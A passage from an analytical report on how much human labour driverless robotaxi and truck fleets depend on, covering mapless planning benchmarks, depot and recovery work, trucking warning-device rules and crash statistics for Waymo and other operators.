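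The two main tests were NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. In NAVSIM, the planner gets one moment from a real drive and commits to a path for four seconds. It earns points for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and driving smoothly. In Bench2Drive, the planner drives longer routes in a simulator, where its actions affect what happens next.

| What the planner received | NAVSIM score (out of 100) | Bench2Drive routes completed successfully |
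|---|---|---|
| Cameras, no map | 93.7 | 30.5% |
| Memories, no cameras | 91.1 | 9.5% |
| Prior map, no cameras | 86.6 | Not reported |
| None of these | 72.9 | 2.4% |

In Löwens and colleagues' tests on NAVSIM, the planner with cameras and no map scored within about a point of the human drivers' 94.8. Without cameras its score fell, and a map recovered about two-thirds of the loss. Cameras and maps evidently supply much of the same information, so a vehicle with a clear view may gain little from a map. But the researchers did not test cameras and a map together, so their results don't show how much a map adds to cameras.

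They also warn that NAVSIM scores can mislead. If the car is already braking when the test begins, its speed and acceleration reveal that something is ahead, and a blind planner can keep braking. Bench2Drive's routes start from a standstill, and the planner did far worse on them without cameras. A memory of the road therefore can't replace seeing the traffic. Even with cameras, though, this planner failed on more than two-thirds of the routes, far too many for a public road.

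In another test, more relevant to mapless driving, they removed all Pittsburgh data from the camera-based planner's training and then tested it only in Pittsburgh. It scored 42.7 on a harder version of NAVSIM, compared with 39.0 when its training had included the city. They got a similar result with two simulated towns. The planner had therefore not relied on memorising local streets, which supports the idea that software can drive in a city it has never seen.

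*Unified Map Prior Encoder for Mapping and Planning* (2026) added map data to a planner with cameras. On average, the planned path moved 0.30 metres closer to the human driver's, and the collision rate fell by 0.10 percentage points. The gain is hard to interpret because the researchers used nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. Löwens and colleagues point out that even a planner without cameras can score surprisingly well on it.

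An outdated map can do more harm than having none. *NavMapFusion* (2025) combined cameras with an ordinary navigation map, which shows streets as simple lines. When the researchers deleted more than 70 percent of those lines at random, the system mapped the road less accurately than it did with no navigation map. It relied on the map so heavily that it sometimes left out parts of the road its sensors could detect. Deleting 10 percent of the lines during training made the system more robust and kept it competitive when the map was complete. *Uni-PrevPredMap* (Peng et al., 2025) likewise trains its system both with and without a prior map. Engineers can therefore reduce the harm from a bad map without hiring more people to correct it.

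### Waymo and Aurora with maps, Tesla and Wayve without

Waymo provides the strongest evidence for maps, though its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) modestly calls the map "another input", most helpful in poor visibility and on complicated roads. The company uses maps to speed up validation in a new city, so that it can carry riders without a driver from the first trip. It does not claim that its cars need maps to drive.

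Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to a safety update reported by CleanTechnica. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) claims more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. The comparison is Waymo's own and reflects the whole system, including lidar, radar and remote assistance, so we can't tell how much the maps contributed.

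Aurora's record is much shorter. By January 2026, its trucks had driven 250,000 driverless miles on Texas routes such as Dallas to Houston without a collision that the company attributed to its ADS. An observer still rode in the trucks then at a partner's request, and Aurora planned to launch trucks without one in the second quarter of the year. From this record, we can be 95 percent confident only that such collisions happen less than once every 83,000 miles.

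Tesla, by contrast, avoids high-precision maps. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in 2019 that they make a driving system brittle, because it can't adapt when the road changes. Tesla's cars drive with cameras instead of lidar, but they still use some prior information. At a company event in 2022, Tesla's engineers explained that the software supplements the camera images with a coarse map that includes details such as the number of lanes.

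Tesla now carries passengers with no employee in the car. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) that Fort Worth became the seventh city with this service on November 2, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Tesla added its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, to the Dallas service on November 19, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). People outside the car may still be watching. Early in 2026, BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* described a second car following a robotaxi in Austin, though Tesla had not confirmed its purpose. Tesla's remote staff can also drive a stuck car at low speed.

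It is not clear whether Tesla surveys its service areas before opening them. Neither IT之家 nor Teslarati mentions survey drives in reporting the Fort Worth and Dallas launches. Tesla's customers drive its cameras through most American cities, so it could gather local data without survey cars. Opening one limited area at a time is consistent with local mapping, but also with local testing. Until Tesla discloses what it prepares in each city, its service is good evidence that a fleet can operate without lidar, but weaker evidence that it can operate without local preparation.

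Wayve, a London company, also develops software that learns to drive from data and does not rely on HD maps. It aims to sell the software to carmakers, whose customers may drive anywhere, which makes maps especially unattractive. Through 2025, Wayve's public demonstrations had a safety driver behind the wheel to correct the software's mistakes. These demonstrations can show that the software copes with unfamiliar streets, but they don't provide a driverless safety record to compare with Waymo's.

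### What a mapless service would prove

By September 3, 2026, Tesla had driven just over 1 million miles without a monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). That is too few miles to compare the fleet's serious-crash rate with that of human drivers. If human drivers have one serious-injury crash every 5 million miles, a fleet exactly as safe would have an 82 percent chance of driving 1 million miles without one, and a fleet twice as dangerous would still have a 67 percent chance. Under the same assumption, the fleet would have to drive 15 million miles without such a crash to show with 95 percent confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

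Dallas offers a fairer comparison than the national totals because Waymo and Tesla both carry the public there. Waymo started its Dallas service in February and had carried nearly 150,000 riders by the time it opened the service to everyone (Waymo, 2026). Researchers could compare crashes, blocked lanes and hours of human support per mile on the same streets in the same weather. But the companies' sensors and remote staff also differ, so if Tesla did worse, its lack of a prior map might not be the reason.

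If Tesla did equally well without surveying the streets first, that would show that a service like Tesla's can reach that level of safety without detailed prior maps. Waymo might still need them to be safer than that or to run in heavy fog, and a truck at highway speed might need them to see far enough ahead. The result also wouldn't show that Tesla depends less on people. If dropping the map saved the 0.8 hours of labelling and checking in the earlier example but raised remote assistance by more than 28 percent from Waymo's 2.9 hours, total human support would go up.

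The human work in mapping matters more than the map itself in judging whether fleets use people because their labour is cheap or because they are necessary. Most of that work looks removable. Software already drafts labels that Aurora's staff used to draw, and fleets report changes automatically. It is harder to tell whether human checks could be removed, because neither Waymo nor Aurora publishes how many errors its staff catch. Both companies still use a person for the first drive, but a vehicle that could safely drive an unmapped street could also survey it. Progress in mapless driving would then remove people from mapping even at companies that kept their maps.

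## Depots, breakdowns and cargo: whether machines can do the physical work

Remote assistants and map staff supply information, so better software can take over much of their work. But software alone can't wipe a seat or lift a wheel, so to run depots and recover vehicles without people, a company needs machines that can handle objects, or vehicles that need less handling.

### A shift at a Waymo depot

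The fullest account of daily depot work is *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), an interview with an anonymous contractor in the San Francisco magazine *Bay Area Current*. The contractor, called Robotaxi Handler, worked at several of Waymo's San Francisco depots in July 2026. According to *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026), a French account of the interview, the handlers work for an outside company, Transdev. Mechanics work for Waymo at a separate workshop.

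Handlers look after zones of a car park where the robotaxis charge. During charging, they clean the sensors and cabin, move the car's recorded data to external storage, and check that software updates have downloaded. They can stop a spinning lidar to inspect and wipe it. A work phone lists each car's faults, most of which have a set remedy. Sometimes the remedy is to switch the car off for 30 minutes. Handlers clear a fault called "move vehicle" by moving the car forward a few centimetres.

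Waymo's cars already drive themselves to their chargers, so the company doesn't have to pay people to move them around the lot, a representative pointed out during the visit described in Understanding AI's *Waymo’s investments in San Francisco may be paying off*. But the handler told Reist that cars entering and leaving often block each other, each waiting for another to move. Managers discourage handlers from stepping in because they want the cars to learn to clear jams themselves. When 50 cars are stuck and passers-by are shouting, the handlers step in anyway. They have to board each car, disengage the automated driving system (ADS) and enter a reason. If the Wi-Fi is poor, they also have to physically connect their phone to the car.

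This is one worker's account, in a magazine openly hostile to Waymo. Its description of the daily routine is still believable, because a handler sees that routine every shift. The handler is a weaker source on remote operations. Guillaud reports the handler's claim that staff in the Philippines can take control of a stuck car, but McNamara's letter to Senator Markey contradicts this claim.

Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that about 70 people work at each Waymo depot and that the fleet has over 3,800 cars. If each of Waymo's 15 cities had one depot, each depot would serve about 250 cars. If depot staff work 40 hours a week and the cars drive as far as they did in early 2026, each depot would use about 8 hours of labour per 1,000 miles, compared with 2.9 for remote assistance. A depot would need to serve more than 700 cars to match the remote assistance figure.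 San Francisco alone has several depots, so the average depot probably serves fewer than 250 cars.

Handlers earn $29 an hour, so their labour costs about 24 cents a mile before Transdev adds its overheads. Remote assistance costs around six cents a mile at the $20 an hour assumed earlier. Waymo could therefore save more on labour at the depot than in remote assistance.

Finding workers doesn't seem difficult. The A.V. Club's *Read This* quotes the handler, who was surprised to get the job without an interview. The handler also says Waymo's depot workers are hired "for our capacity to do labor and not for our labor itself". A person on hand can plug in a car, wipe up vomit and restart a computer in the same hour, whereas a company would need a different machine for each job.

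The table lists the main physical tasks for both kinds of fleet. The frequency of tyre work is an estimate, explained below.

| Task | How often | Who does it now | Machines in use | What is still difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in or fuelling | Two to four charges a day for a robotaxi | Depot handlers, truck-yard staff | Charging arms at some ports; a robotaxi version is in pilot | The occasional failed connection |
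| Cleaning the cabin | At charging stops, with most mess on weekend nights | Handlers and specialist cleaners | None at Waymo | Mess of any kind, anywhere in the cabin |
| Cleaning sensors | At charging stops | Handlers | Camera washers on Tesla's test Cybercab | Dirt that washing leaves behind |
| Calibration | After repairs, or when a sensor shifts | Technicians | Software that compares sensors | Fitting and fixing the hardware |
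| Tyres | About nine rotations a year per robotaxi | Mechanics | None at Waymo | Seized bolts and unexpected damage |
| Inspection | Before each truck trip; at depot stops for cars | Inspectors and handlers | Built-in fault detection | Faults that no sensor covers |
| Recovery | Rarely for one car, often for a large fleet | Tow drivers, field crews, police, passers-by | None at Waymo | Unplanned places and positions |
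| Loading and securing cargo | At both ends of a truck's trip | Warehouse staff | Conveyor and roller floors for uniform pallets | Mixed or awkward loads |

### Plugging in the car

A robot arm can connect a charging cable. The M1, built by the Dutch-American company Rocsys, slides along an overhead rail and serves up to ten parking bays. It detects the car, opens the charging port, plugs in the cable and later removes it. Electrek's *Rocsys unveils hands-free charging system for robotaxis, raises $13M* reports that Rocsys has already used its technology in ports and has signed a deal with a robotaxi company it won't name. InsideEVs describes the M1 itself as a pilot, with an official launch due in 2027.

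Rocsys claims that more than 99.9 percent of its robots' charging attempts succeed in live use. At 99.9 percent, a 50-bay depot that charges ten cars per bay each day would have one failure every two days on average. A person would still have to deal with each failure, but could cover many bays or even several nearby depots.

Saving money is harder. If a handler spends two minutes per charge on plugging and unplugging, including the walk, the depot spends about 6,100 hours a year on this work, or $176,000 at $29 an hour. Rocsys promises to save a depot of this size up to $1.7 million a year, almost ten times as much, so it must be counting other benefits, such as more productive staff or cars that spend less time waiting for a free worker. Rocsys sells the machine, and Electrek gives no results from a robotaxi depot to support the promise.

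Charging is also a small part of the work. At three charges a day, a Waymo car needs six minutes of a handler's time for every 190 miles it drives, or about half an hour per 1,000 miles, which is about 6 percent of the estimated 8 hours. A commenter on Electrek's article suspected that plugging in can't be much of a bottleneck, or Waymo would have fitted wireless charging already, and added that people have to be there to check and clean the cars anyway. This strongly supports the cheap-labour explanation. A charging robot saves little while the person it replaces must stay for other tasks, so the first robots at a depot will usually look like a poor investment even if a fully automated depot would be profitable.

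Trucks pose a similar problem on a larger scale. Rocsys has shown a self-driving electric truck that charges itself. The company also works with the truck maker Autocar on hands-free chargers. A diesel truck needs a hose instead of a cable, but the machine still has to find an opening of known shape at a planned site. This doesn't require the kind of human judgement that a crash scene does.

### Tesla's wireless charger and cleaning robot

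When Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in October 2024, Elon Musk said the car would charge without a cable, by induction from a pad beneath it, and had no charging port, InsideEVs reported. A video Tesla released at the time, described by Teslarati, showed the car driving up to the charger and opening its doors for a machine that cleared out rubbish and wiped the display.

More recent reports suggest that Tesla has moved toward using an ordinary plug. In January 2026, 32cars.ru (2026) described footage of an employee connecting a prototype to a Supercharger by hand. In March, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that Tesla had given the production test car a physical port instead of wireless charging to save money. The two reports agree, but neither outlet is a strong source, and a later Electrek article still described the Cybercab as charging wirelessly.

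Tesla hasn't abandoned the idea, however. The US communications regulator granted the company a waiver for a radio signal that guides the car into position over the pad (Notebookcheck, 2026). *Tesla patents reveal key tech behind the Cybercab's wireless charging pad* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that two of the company's wireless charging patents became public in August. Patents and radio permits show that a company is working on a technology, but they aren't evidence of regular use. The evidence for the cleaning robot is even weaker, since a promotional video doesn't show how often the machine fails or what it can't clean.

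If Tesla did drop wireless charging to save money, its decision would fit the cheap-labour explanation very well. The company would have rejected a way to eliminate a human task because a port and a worker cost less.

### Cleaning cabins and sensors

Removing the driver probably makes cabins dirtier. The Autopian argues that most people are less likely to leave a mess when a driver is present, and that a passenger who feels sick can ask a driver to pull over. Tesla charges riders a fee for messes, which may discourage some of them. The Waymo handler described vomit and faeces as a constant problem, especially on weekend nights. Cars that need more than a quick wipe go to specialist cleaners.

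A machine could vacuum a flat floor or wipe a screen in a known position, but it would have much more trouble finding a small amount of vomit in a seat-belt buckle, deciding whether a stain is wet, or telling a passenger's medicine from rubbish. Companies can make cleaning easier by designing interiors with smooth seats, fewer gaps and removable covers. Tesla's test car has a camera to detect items left in the boot. The Next Web's *Rocsys raises $13M* reports that Rocsys eventually wants to automate interior cleaning and inspection too, so even a company that specialises in automating depots has put charging first.

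Sensors are easier to clean by machine because they are hard, smooth and always in the same place. Internet Info Agency reports that every outside camera on the Cybercab test car has a high-pressure washer. Waymo has had technicians looking after its sensors since at least 2018, when they did this work at its first operations centre near Phoenix (Waymo, 2018). Washers should reduce routine wiping, but someone still has to notice when a lens is scratched rather than dirty, unless the car can work that out from a blurred patch that remains after every wash.

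### Calibration, tyres and repairs

Calibration establishes exactly where each sensor points. Small errors matter because their effect grows with distance. If a lidar points half a degree to one side, the ADS will misplace an object 100 metres away by almost 90 centimetres, enough to put a cyclist in the wrong lane. Software can detect the misalignment if two sensors place the same wall in different positions. It can often correct the error by calculation, but it can't tighten a loose bracket or replace a cracked sensor. Fortune includes calibration among the work that people still do for Waymo.

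The absence of robots for a depot job is weak evidence that machines can't do it, because the job may be too small to justify buying one. Suppose that a robotaxi needs its tyres rotated every 7,500 miles, which takes 20 minutes, and replaced every 40,000 miles, which takes an hour. This work averages about four minutes per 1,000 miles. For a depot with 250 cars, each driving 69,000 miles a year, it costs about $35,000 a year at a handler's wage, and perhaps twice that at a skilled mechanic's. To save money, a robot would have to cost less than that each year, including its own repairs.

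Unlike the cars in an ordinary garage, a fleet's cars are nearly identical, so a robot in a fixed bay could be programmed with where every wheel bolt should be. It could leave seized bolts, damaged threads and nails in awkward places for a person. Such a machine seems well within reach of engineers who designed the car and the bay together, but at present fleet sizes there is too little of this work to give them much reason to try.

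Other repairs vary more. A mechanic who replaces a bumper after a crash might find a bent bracket behind it, a torn cable behind that, and a clip that broke as the bumper came off, and each discovery changes the next step. A company can avoid some of this by grouping parts into modules that a machine can swap whole. This simplifies the depot's work, but somebody elsewhere still has to repair or scrap the damaged module.

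### When a car stops in the street

A robotaxi can't drive with an open door, and Waymo's current cars can't close their own doors. In *When robot taxis get stuck, a secret army of humans*, Bonos describes a Waymo that stopped on the Sunset Strip in Los Angeles and asked passers-by to close a rear door. One of them, Don Adkins, thought the door looked closed and was going to ignore the request. After a driver stuck behind the car began to honk, Adkins stepped into the street and pushed the door shut.

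If nobody volunteers, Waymo pays for help through a towing app called Honk. Jacobs reports in *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20* that fees are about $22 to $24 for closing a door and $60 to $80 for a tow. One company in Inglewood gets up to three Waymo calls a week. Others deal with jammed seat belts and batteries that ran out before the car reached a charger. Waymo says door problems are "not too common".

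Those fees make it easy to leave the problem unfixed. Powered doors that added $600 to the cost of a car lasting five years would pay for themselves if the car otherwise needed more than five door calls a year, at $24 a call. Counting delays to riders and traffic would lower that threshold. Self-closing doors are a well-known technology, and Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* suggests that future Waymo cars may have them. People close Waymo's doors because the company chose a car without powered doors and because paying for help is cheap.

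Some of the labour is even easier to remove. A tow operator in Los Angeles told the Washington Post that her crews can spend ten minutes to an hour looking for a stranded car because Waymo doesn't give them its exact location. Sharing the location would save that time without any new technology. The operator also said that the fees don't always cover her fuel and labour, so Waymo may be getting this help for less than it costs to provide.

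The tow itself is harder to eliminate. Waymo's cars have all-wheel drive and need a flatbed truck, which can't always manoeuvre in a narrow street. A driverless tow truck would have to approach the car from whichever side is open, attach to it, and load it without hitting anything parked nearby. A human crew could also find a flat tyre, locked brakes or a passenger still inside.

Companies can reduce how often this happens. Steakley wrote that Tesla's remote operators can restart a car's systems and lock or unlock its doors, jobs that might otherwise require a visit. Better planning could prevent flat batteries in normal traffic. But when heavy crowds and fireworks caused gridlock in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, many Waymo batteries ran down and the dead cars made the gridlock worse, according to Guillaud. A company with only enough recovery crews for an ordinary day will have too few for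 an event like that.

Police and firefighters can't always move a stranded driverless car. The handler told Reist about a fire where officers couldn't clear a Waymo from the road and remote staff had trouble connecting to it. By the handler's account, the button that disengages the ADS does nothing until the car's software has released it. Officers have driven Waymo cars away elsewhere, so this may be a fault in the procedure rather than a fixed limit. San Francisco's mayor has since asked Congress for rules that would make operators share the location of stranded cars and details of their recovery work.

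### Loading and securing a trailer

Driverless trucks have no passengers to clean up after, but a person or machine still has to load, secure and unload their cargo.

Machines load and unload trailers best when every load is the same. A factory that sends full pallets to one warehouse all day can use conveyors and roller floors to move a whole load into the trailer at once. Warehouses also use robots to lift loose boxes out of trailers. Both methods depend on a level dock, a known trailer and goods of predictable size and weight. A mixed load for several stores is harder because the order of delivery, the weight on each axle and the strength of each package affect where each package should go.

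Securing the cargo can be harder still. Pallets that fill a closed trailer from wall to wall can barely move, so they need few straps. A piece of machinery on an open trailer needs chains placed to suit its shape and tight enough to hold it without damaging it. A robot would have to predict how the load might shift in a turn or an emergency stop, then thread and tension a flexible strap around something it had never handled.

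Better driving software doesn't help with any of this. Split ownership also slows automation. The truck company would benefit from a load that needs no human attention, but the shipper and the receiver usually own the docks and employ the loaders. Each would have to invest in compatible equipment before the truck company could send a trailer between them without people.

### What redesign can remove

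A vehicle that carries no passengers doesn't need anyone to clean up after them, return their lost property or close doors they left open. These jobs therefore come from carrying people rather than from driving without a driver. They still count as necessary for a robotaxi, because the test for residual need holds the service constant and switching to freight would change it.

A second source of human work is the design of today's vehicles and sites. Plugging in, fuelling, wiping sensors, moving data, restarting computers, closing doors, changing tyres at the depot and loading standard pallets all involve known parts in known places. A company can therefore change the vehicle, the building or both until a fairly simple machine can do the job. Machines could probably do most cabin cleaning too, if designers gave up some comfort and left the worst messes to people. Automated charging is the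 furthest advanced, but it hasn't reached full service for robotaxis.

Roadside repair, crash recovery and re-securing a shifted load are different because nobody can design the place where they happen. The worker arrives at an unfamiliar spot, perhaps at night and in the rain, and has to find the fault before fixing it. These jobs require general manual skill, and among physical tasks they are the best evidence that driverless fleets depend on human support by necessity.

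Roadside breakdowns may take up very little of technicians' time. According to PolicyRisk, an automated service that summarises regulations, Aurora reported in an application to the federal truck regulator that 34 trucks travelled over 500,000 miles between October 10, 2025 and January 9, 2026, and had their roadside warning lights on for nearly ten hours in all. If the average stop lasted half an hour, there were about 20 stops, or one every 25,000 miles. If each stop also took four hours of a technician's time, including travel, the total would be about ten minutes per 1,000 miles. The real figure could be lower, because some of the lights may have been on for tests and many stops may have needed no repair.

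Ten minutes is a small fraction of the 8 hours estimated for a robotaxi depot. But the company must have someone within reach of every part of its route, at any hour, for an event that happens to those 34 trucks once or twice a week. It can share that person with other firms, as Waymo does through Honk. It can also tow the truck to a workshop and repair it there under better conditions, leaving only the towing to be done at the roadside. More reliable parts and earlier replacement would make roadside calls rarer, but none of these methods would eliminate them.

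### Warning triangles and inspections

The law can require a person even where the physical work does not. US rules have long required the driver of a stopped truck to warn approaching traffic by placing three reflective triangles or at least six flares around it within ten minutes. A truck with nobody aboard can't comply. Aurora and Waymo, which still had a trucking business at the time, asked for a five-year exemption so that they could use flashing beacons on the cab instead, and for an exception to the rule that warning lamps burn steadily. The regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA, 2023), described the request in a March notice inviting comments.

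The companies cited their own studies, in which motorists were as likely to slow down for the beacons as for triangles. Unions doubted the studies and objected to driverless trucks altogether, according to Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025). FMCSA refused the exemption in December 2024. FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks* quotes its main technical objection, which was that the beacons are only at the front of the cab, while triangles are also placed behind the truck. A driver coming from behind might therefore see the trailer before the beacons. The evidence that the beacons were visible from behind was inconclusive.

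That doubt about safety was reasonable. If beacons had turned out to give less warning than triangles, a truck would have needed triangles even if the law did not require them. But engineers could resolve the doubt by adding lights to the back of the trailer, which would not require a person either.

The regulator reversed its position in October 2025 and gave Aurora a waiver from the warning-device rules, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* (2025). Other companies with Level 4 trucks could use it too. Such waivers can last at most three months, so Aurora has depended on renewals. FMCSA's *Cover Letter to Aurora Operations Inc* (2026) granted one in April, and FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026) covered July 10 to October 9. Overdrive's *Autonomous trucking firms want warning-device waiver extension* (2026) reported that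 Aurora has applied for a five-year exemption. The exemption would also cover other companies, under the terms in FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026). The July waiver suggests that the regulator had not granted the exemption by then.

Between the refusal and the first waiver, Aurora needed a person to set out warning triangles or some other way to comply. The waiver removed that need in a day without any advance in robotics.

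Inspection rules are also written for trucks with drivers. Under federal rules, the driver must be satisfied that the brakes, tyres, lights and other equipment work before setting off. The driver must also check the load again within the first 50 miles, with exceptions such as a sealed trailer that the driver has orders not to open. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of North American truck inspectors, has designed a different procedure for driverless trucks. Trained staff inspect the truck thoroughly before it leaves, and the truck can then report its condition to officers electronically instead of stopping for a routine roadside inspection.

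Under the new procedure, people still do the work, but at the depot instead of on the road. Even without a rule, a careful company would want someone to look for a leaking hose or a cracked wheel, because sensors can't yet find every fault. The second cargo check also has a practical purpose, since straps can loosen as a load settles. A tension sensor on the strap could detect this without stopping the truck, but a company that relied on one for an unsealed load might still need a rule change or another exemption.

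## Whether roads without human traffic would be easier for an AI

Many of the jobs in the earlier sections exist because driverless vehicles share the road with people. Warning triangles protect other drivers, and remote assistants answer questions about school buses, ambulances and badly parked vans. If most of a fleet's difficulties come from other road users, an automated driving system (ADS) might need much less human help on an empty road.

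A road can lose its human traffic in two ways. A government might reserve it for automated vehicles while road crews continue to maintain it. Or everyone might leave the area, as in an evacuation, in which case the road also loses the people who keep it usable.

On an abandoned road, an ADS would no longer meet drivers, cyclists, pedestrians or police officers. It would have no passengers, and nobody could sue its owner over an injury. There would be no new roadworks or newly double-parked vans. Rain, fog, darkness and steep hills would remain, and animals would probably use the road more. Fallen trees, rubble, potholes and dead traffic signals would become more common because nobody would clear or repair them, and abandoned vehicles would stay where their drivers left them.

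### Crashes that involve other people

Other road users are the main contributors to most crashes involving driverless cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined crashes of Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, and have submitted the study to a journal. Companies had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside as it turns into a car park (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026), so the researchers kept only the 159 crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. They judged the automated vehicle the likely main contributor in 23 of these, or 14 percent.

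Of the 159 crashes, 64 happened while a Waymo was driving with nobody at the wheel. In 54 of these, the researchers judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor, and in 28 it was standing still. Only four involved a single vehicle, so the other 60 could not have happened on a road with no other vehicles.

Waymo drove about 50 million miles in that period and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. It improved most on the kind of crash that its own software controls. Its cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind only 40 percent less often than they hit human-driven ones.

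Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found a similar pattern over 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at junctions was 96 percent lower than for human drivers, and the rate of single-vehicle injury crashes was also significantly lower. Waymo has since published larger counts of crashes with a reported injury.

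| Type of injury crash | Waymo's cars | Expected from human drivers over the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 73 | 139 |
| Vehicles collide at a junction | 13 | 340 |
| Vehicles collide side to side | 11 | 57 |
| A first crash leads to another | 19 | 46 |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist involved | 21 | 175 |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 60 |
| Other | 3 | 17 |

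Only two of Waymo's 142 crashes in the table involved a single vehicle. Waymo also reports no single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag inflated, and would expect human drivers to have had 54. These figures are the company's own, but they agree with the IIHS study.

The preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports. Most companies don't publish their mileage, so Jang compared the mix of crashes instead of the rate. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless ones about eight times as often as driverless ones hit them, compared with a ratio of one to one for human drivers.

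The companies write these reports, which may affect the results. Jang used an AI model to classify the written accounts and found that its classifications tended to reflect the operator's point of view. Data on where the vehicles touched showed that the automated vehicle struck the other in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the contact data. A car that often brakes abruptly could also cause other drivers to run into it, though Jang found no sign of this in the rear-end crashes.

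Removing people would clearly make the road safer, but it might not reduce the need for help nearly as much. Waymo's rate is one crash every 780,000 miles, whereas its remote staff answer a request every 4 to 57 miles under the earlier assumptions. A car that stops safely in front of a fallen tree adds nothing to the crash record but may need somebody to move the tree. Waymo also achieved its low rate of single-vehicle crashes on roads that people keep clear.

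### Predicting people and coordinating with machines

An ADS has to predict where other road users will be several seconds ahead. At 30 mph, a car travels 40 metres in three seconds. In that time, a pedestrian at the kerb could walk four metres into the road or stay where she is. Her choice depends on whether she has seen the car and what she expects it to do, so the car's movements affect the behaviour the ADS has to predict.

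The possibilities multiply when several people are near a car. If five people each have three plausible next moves, there are 243 combinations. The car may never move if it prepares for the worst of them, but it may hit somebody if it prepares only for the most likely.

Tandon and colleagues point out that human drivers settle many of these situations by eye contact and unspoken negotiation. They describe a draft standard, IEEE P3474, for measuring whether an automated vehicle behaves in ways people can understand and predict, for example when right of way is unclear. A vehicle on a road without people wouldn't need this skill.

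Automated vehicles can transmit their plans to each other instead of having to predict each other's movements. In 2008, the computer scientists Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone proposed using this ability to replace traffic lights. In their system, a computer called an intersection manager reserves space and time in the junction for each vehicle.

We can picture the junction as a grid of small squares. An approaching vehicle sends its expected arrival time, speed and direction, and the manager calculates which squares it would occupy at each moment. If those squares are free, the manager reserves them and the vehicle tries to arrive on time. If another vehicle has already reserved one of them for the same moment, the manager rejects the request, and the vehicle slows down and sends another. Vehicles from different directions can therefore cross together as long as they are never in the same square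 at once, whereas a traffic light often keeps vehicles waiting while the junction is empty.

*A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) reports that Dresner and Stone's simulations found drastically shorter delays than with traffic lights when every vehicle was autonomous and traffic was balanced between directions. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) describes how later researchers added auctions, in which vehicles whose drivers value their time more can bid for an earlier crossing.

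Parks-Young and Sharon (2022), in *Technical Report*, object that many such systems ignore human drivers or rely on simplistic simulations. On a road with only automated vehicles, just the objection to the simulations applies. A real vehicle might skid on ice or lose its radio link and miss its reservation, so it would need sensors and a safe way to respond.

Shorter queues are of little use on a nearly empty road. Coordination would reduce the need for human support mainly by letting automated vehicles settle deadlocks. If two of them met head-on in a narrow street, they could agree which one should reverse, without having to negotiate with a human driver. Coordination can't clear a fallen tree, however, and an intersection manager needs electricity and repairs just as a traffic light does. On an abandoned road, vehicles would do better to negotiate directly, using the distributed methods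 that Parks-Young and Sharon also mention.

### Mistakes when nobody can be hurt

An ADS can take more risks if a crash can't injure anyone. Suppose it detects a dark patch that could be a shadow or a deep hole. Let p be the chance that driving on will cause a crash, C the cost of the crash and S the cost of stopping. Driving on is worthwhile if the expected loss is smaller than the cost of stopping:

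p·C < S, or p < S / C

The following figures are invented to show how much the answer can change.

| | Busy street | Abandoned road |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a crash | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of stopping | $20 | $5,000 |
| Highest acceptable chance of a crash | 0.002% | 10% |

On the busy street, a crash might injure somebody, while stopping only causes a short delay and takes up a remote assistant's attention. A crash on the abandoned road damages only the vehicle and its cargo, but stopping there is far worse because nobody can help, and the vehicle may have to give up its trip. In this example, the acceptable risk is 5,000 times higher on the abandoned road.

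Showing that a system was good enough would also take less driving. On the assumptions used earlier, a fleet would need 15 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. If the only concern were losing vehicles worth $100,000 each, a company might accept one loss per million miles, which would cost ten cents a mile. Three million miles without a loss would show, with the same confidence, that the loss rate was no higher than that.

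Vehicles could also drive more slowly. At 10 mph, a vehicle has one thirty-sixth of the kinetic energy it has at 60 mph, so a collision would do much less damage. If the vehicle builds a map as it drives that reaches 30 metres ahead, the map would cover nearly seven seconds of driving at 10 mph, compared with about one second at 65 mph. The main drawback would be a longer trip, since there would be no impatient passengers or queue of traffic behind.

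Stopping would be safer as well, since a stationary vehicle couldn't block an ambulance or surprise a human driver.

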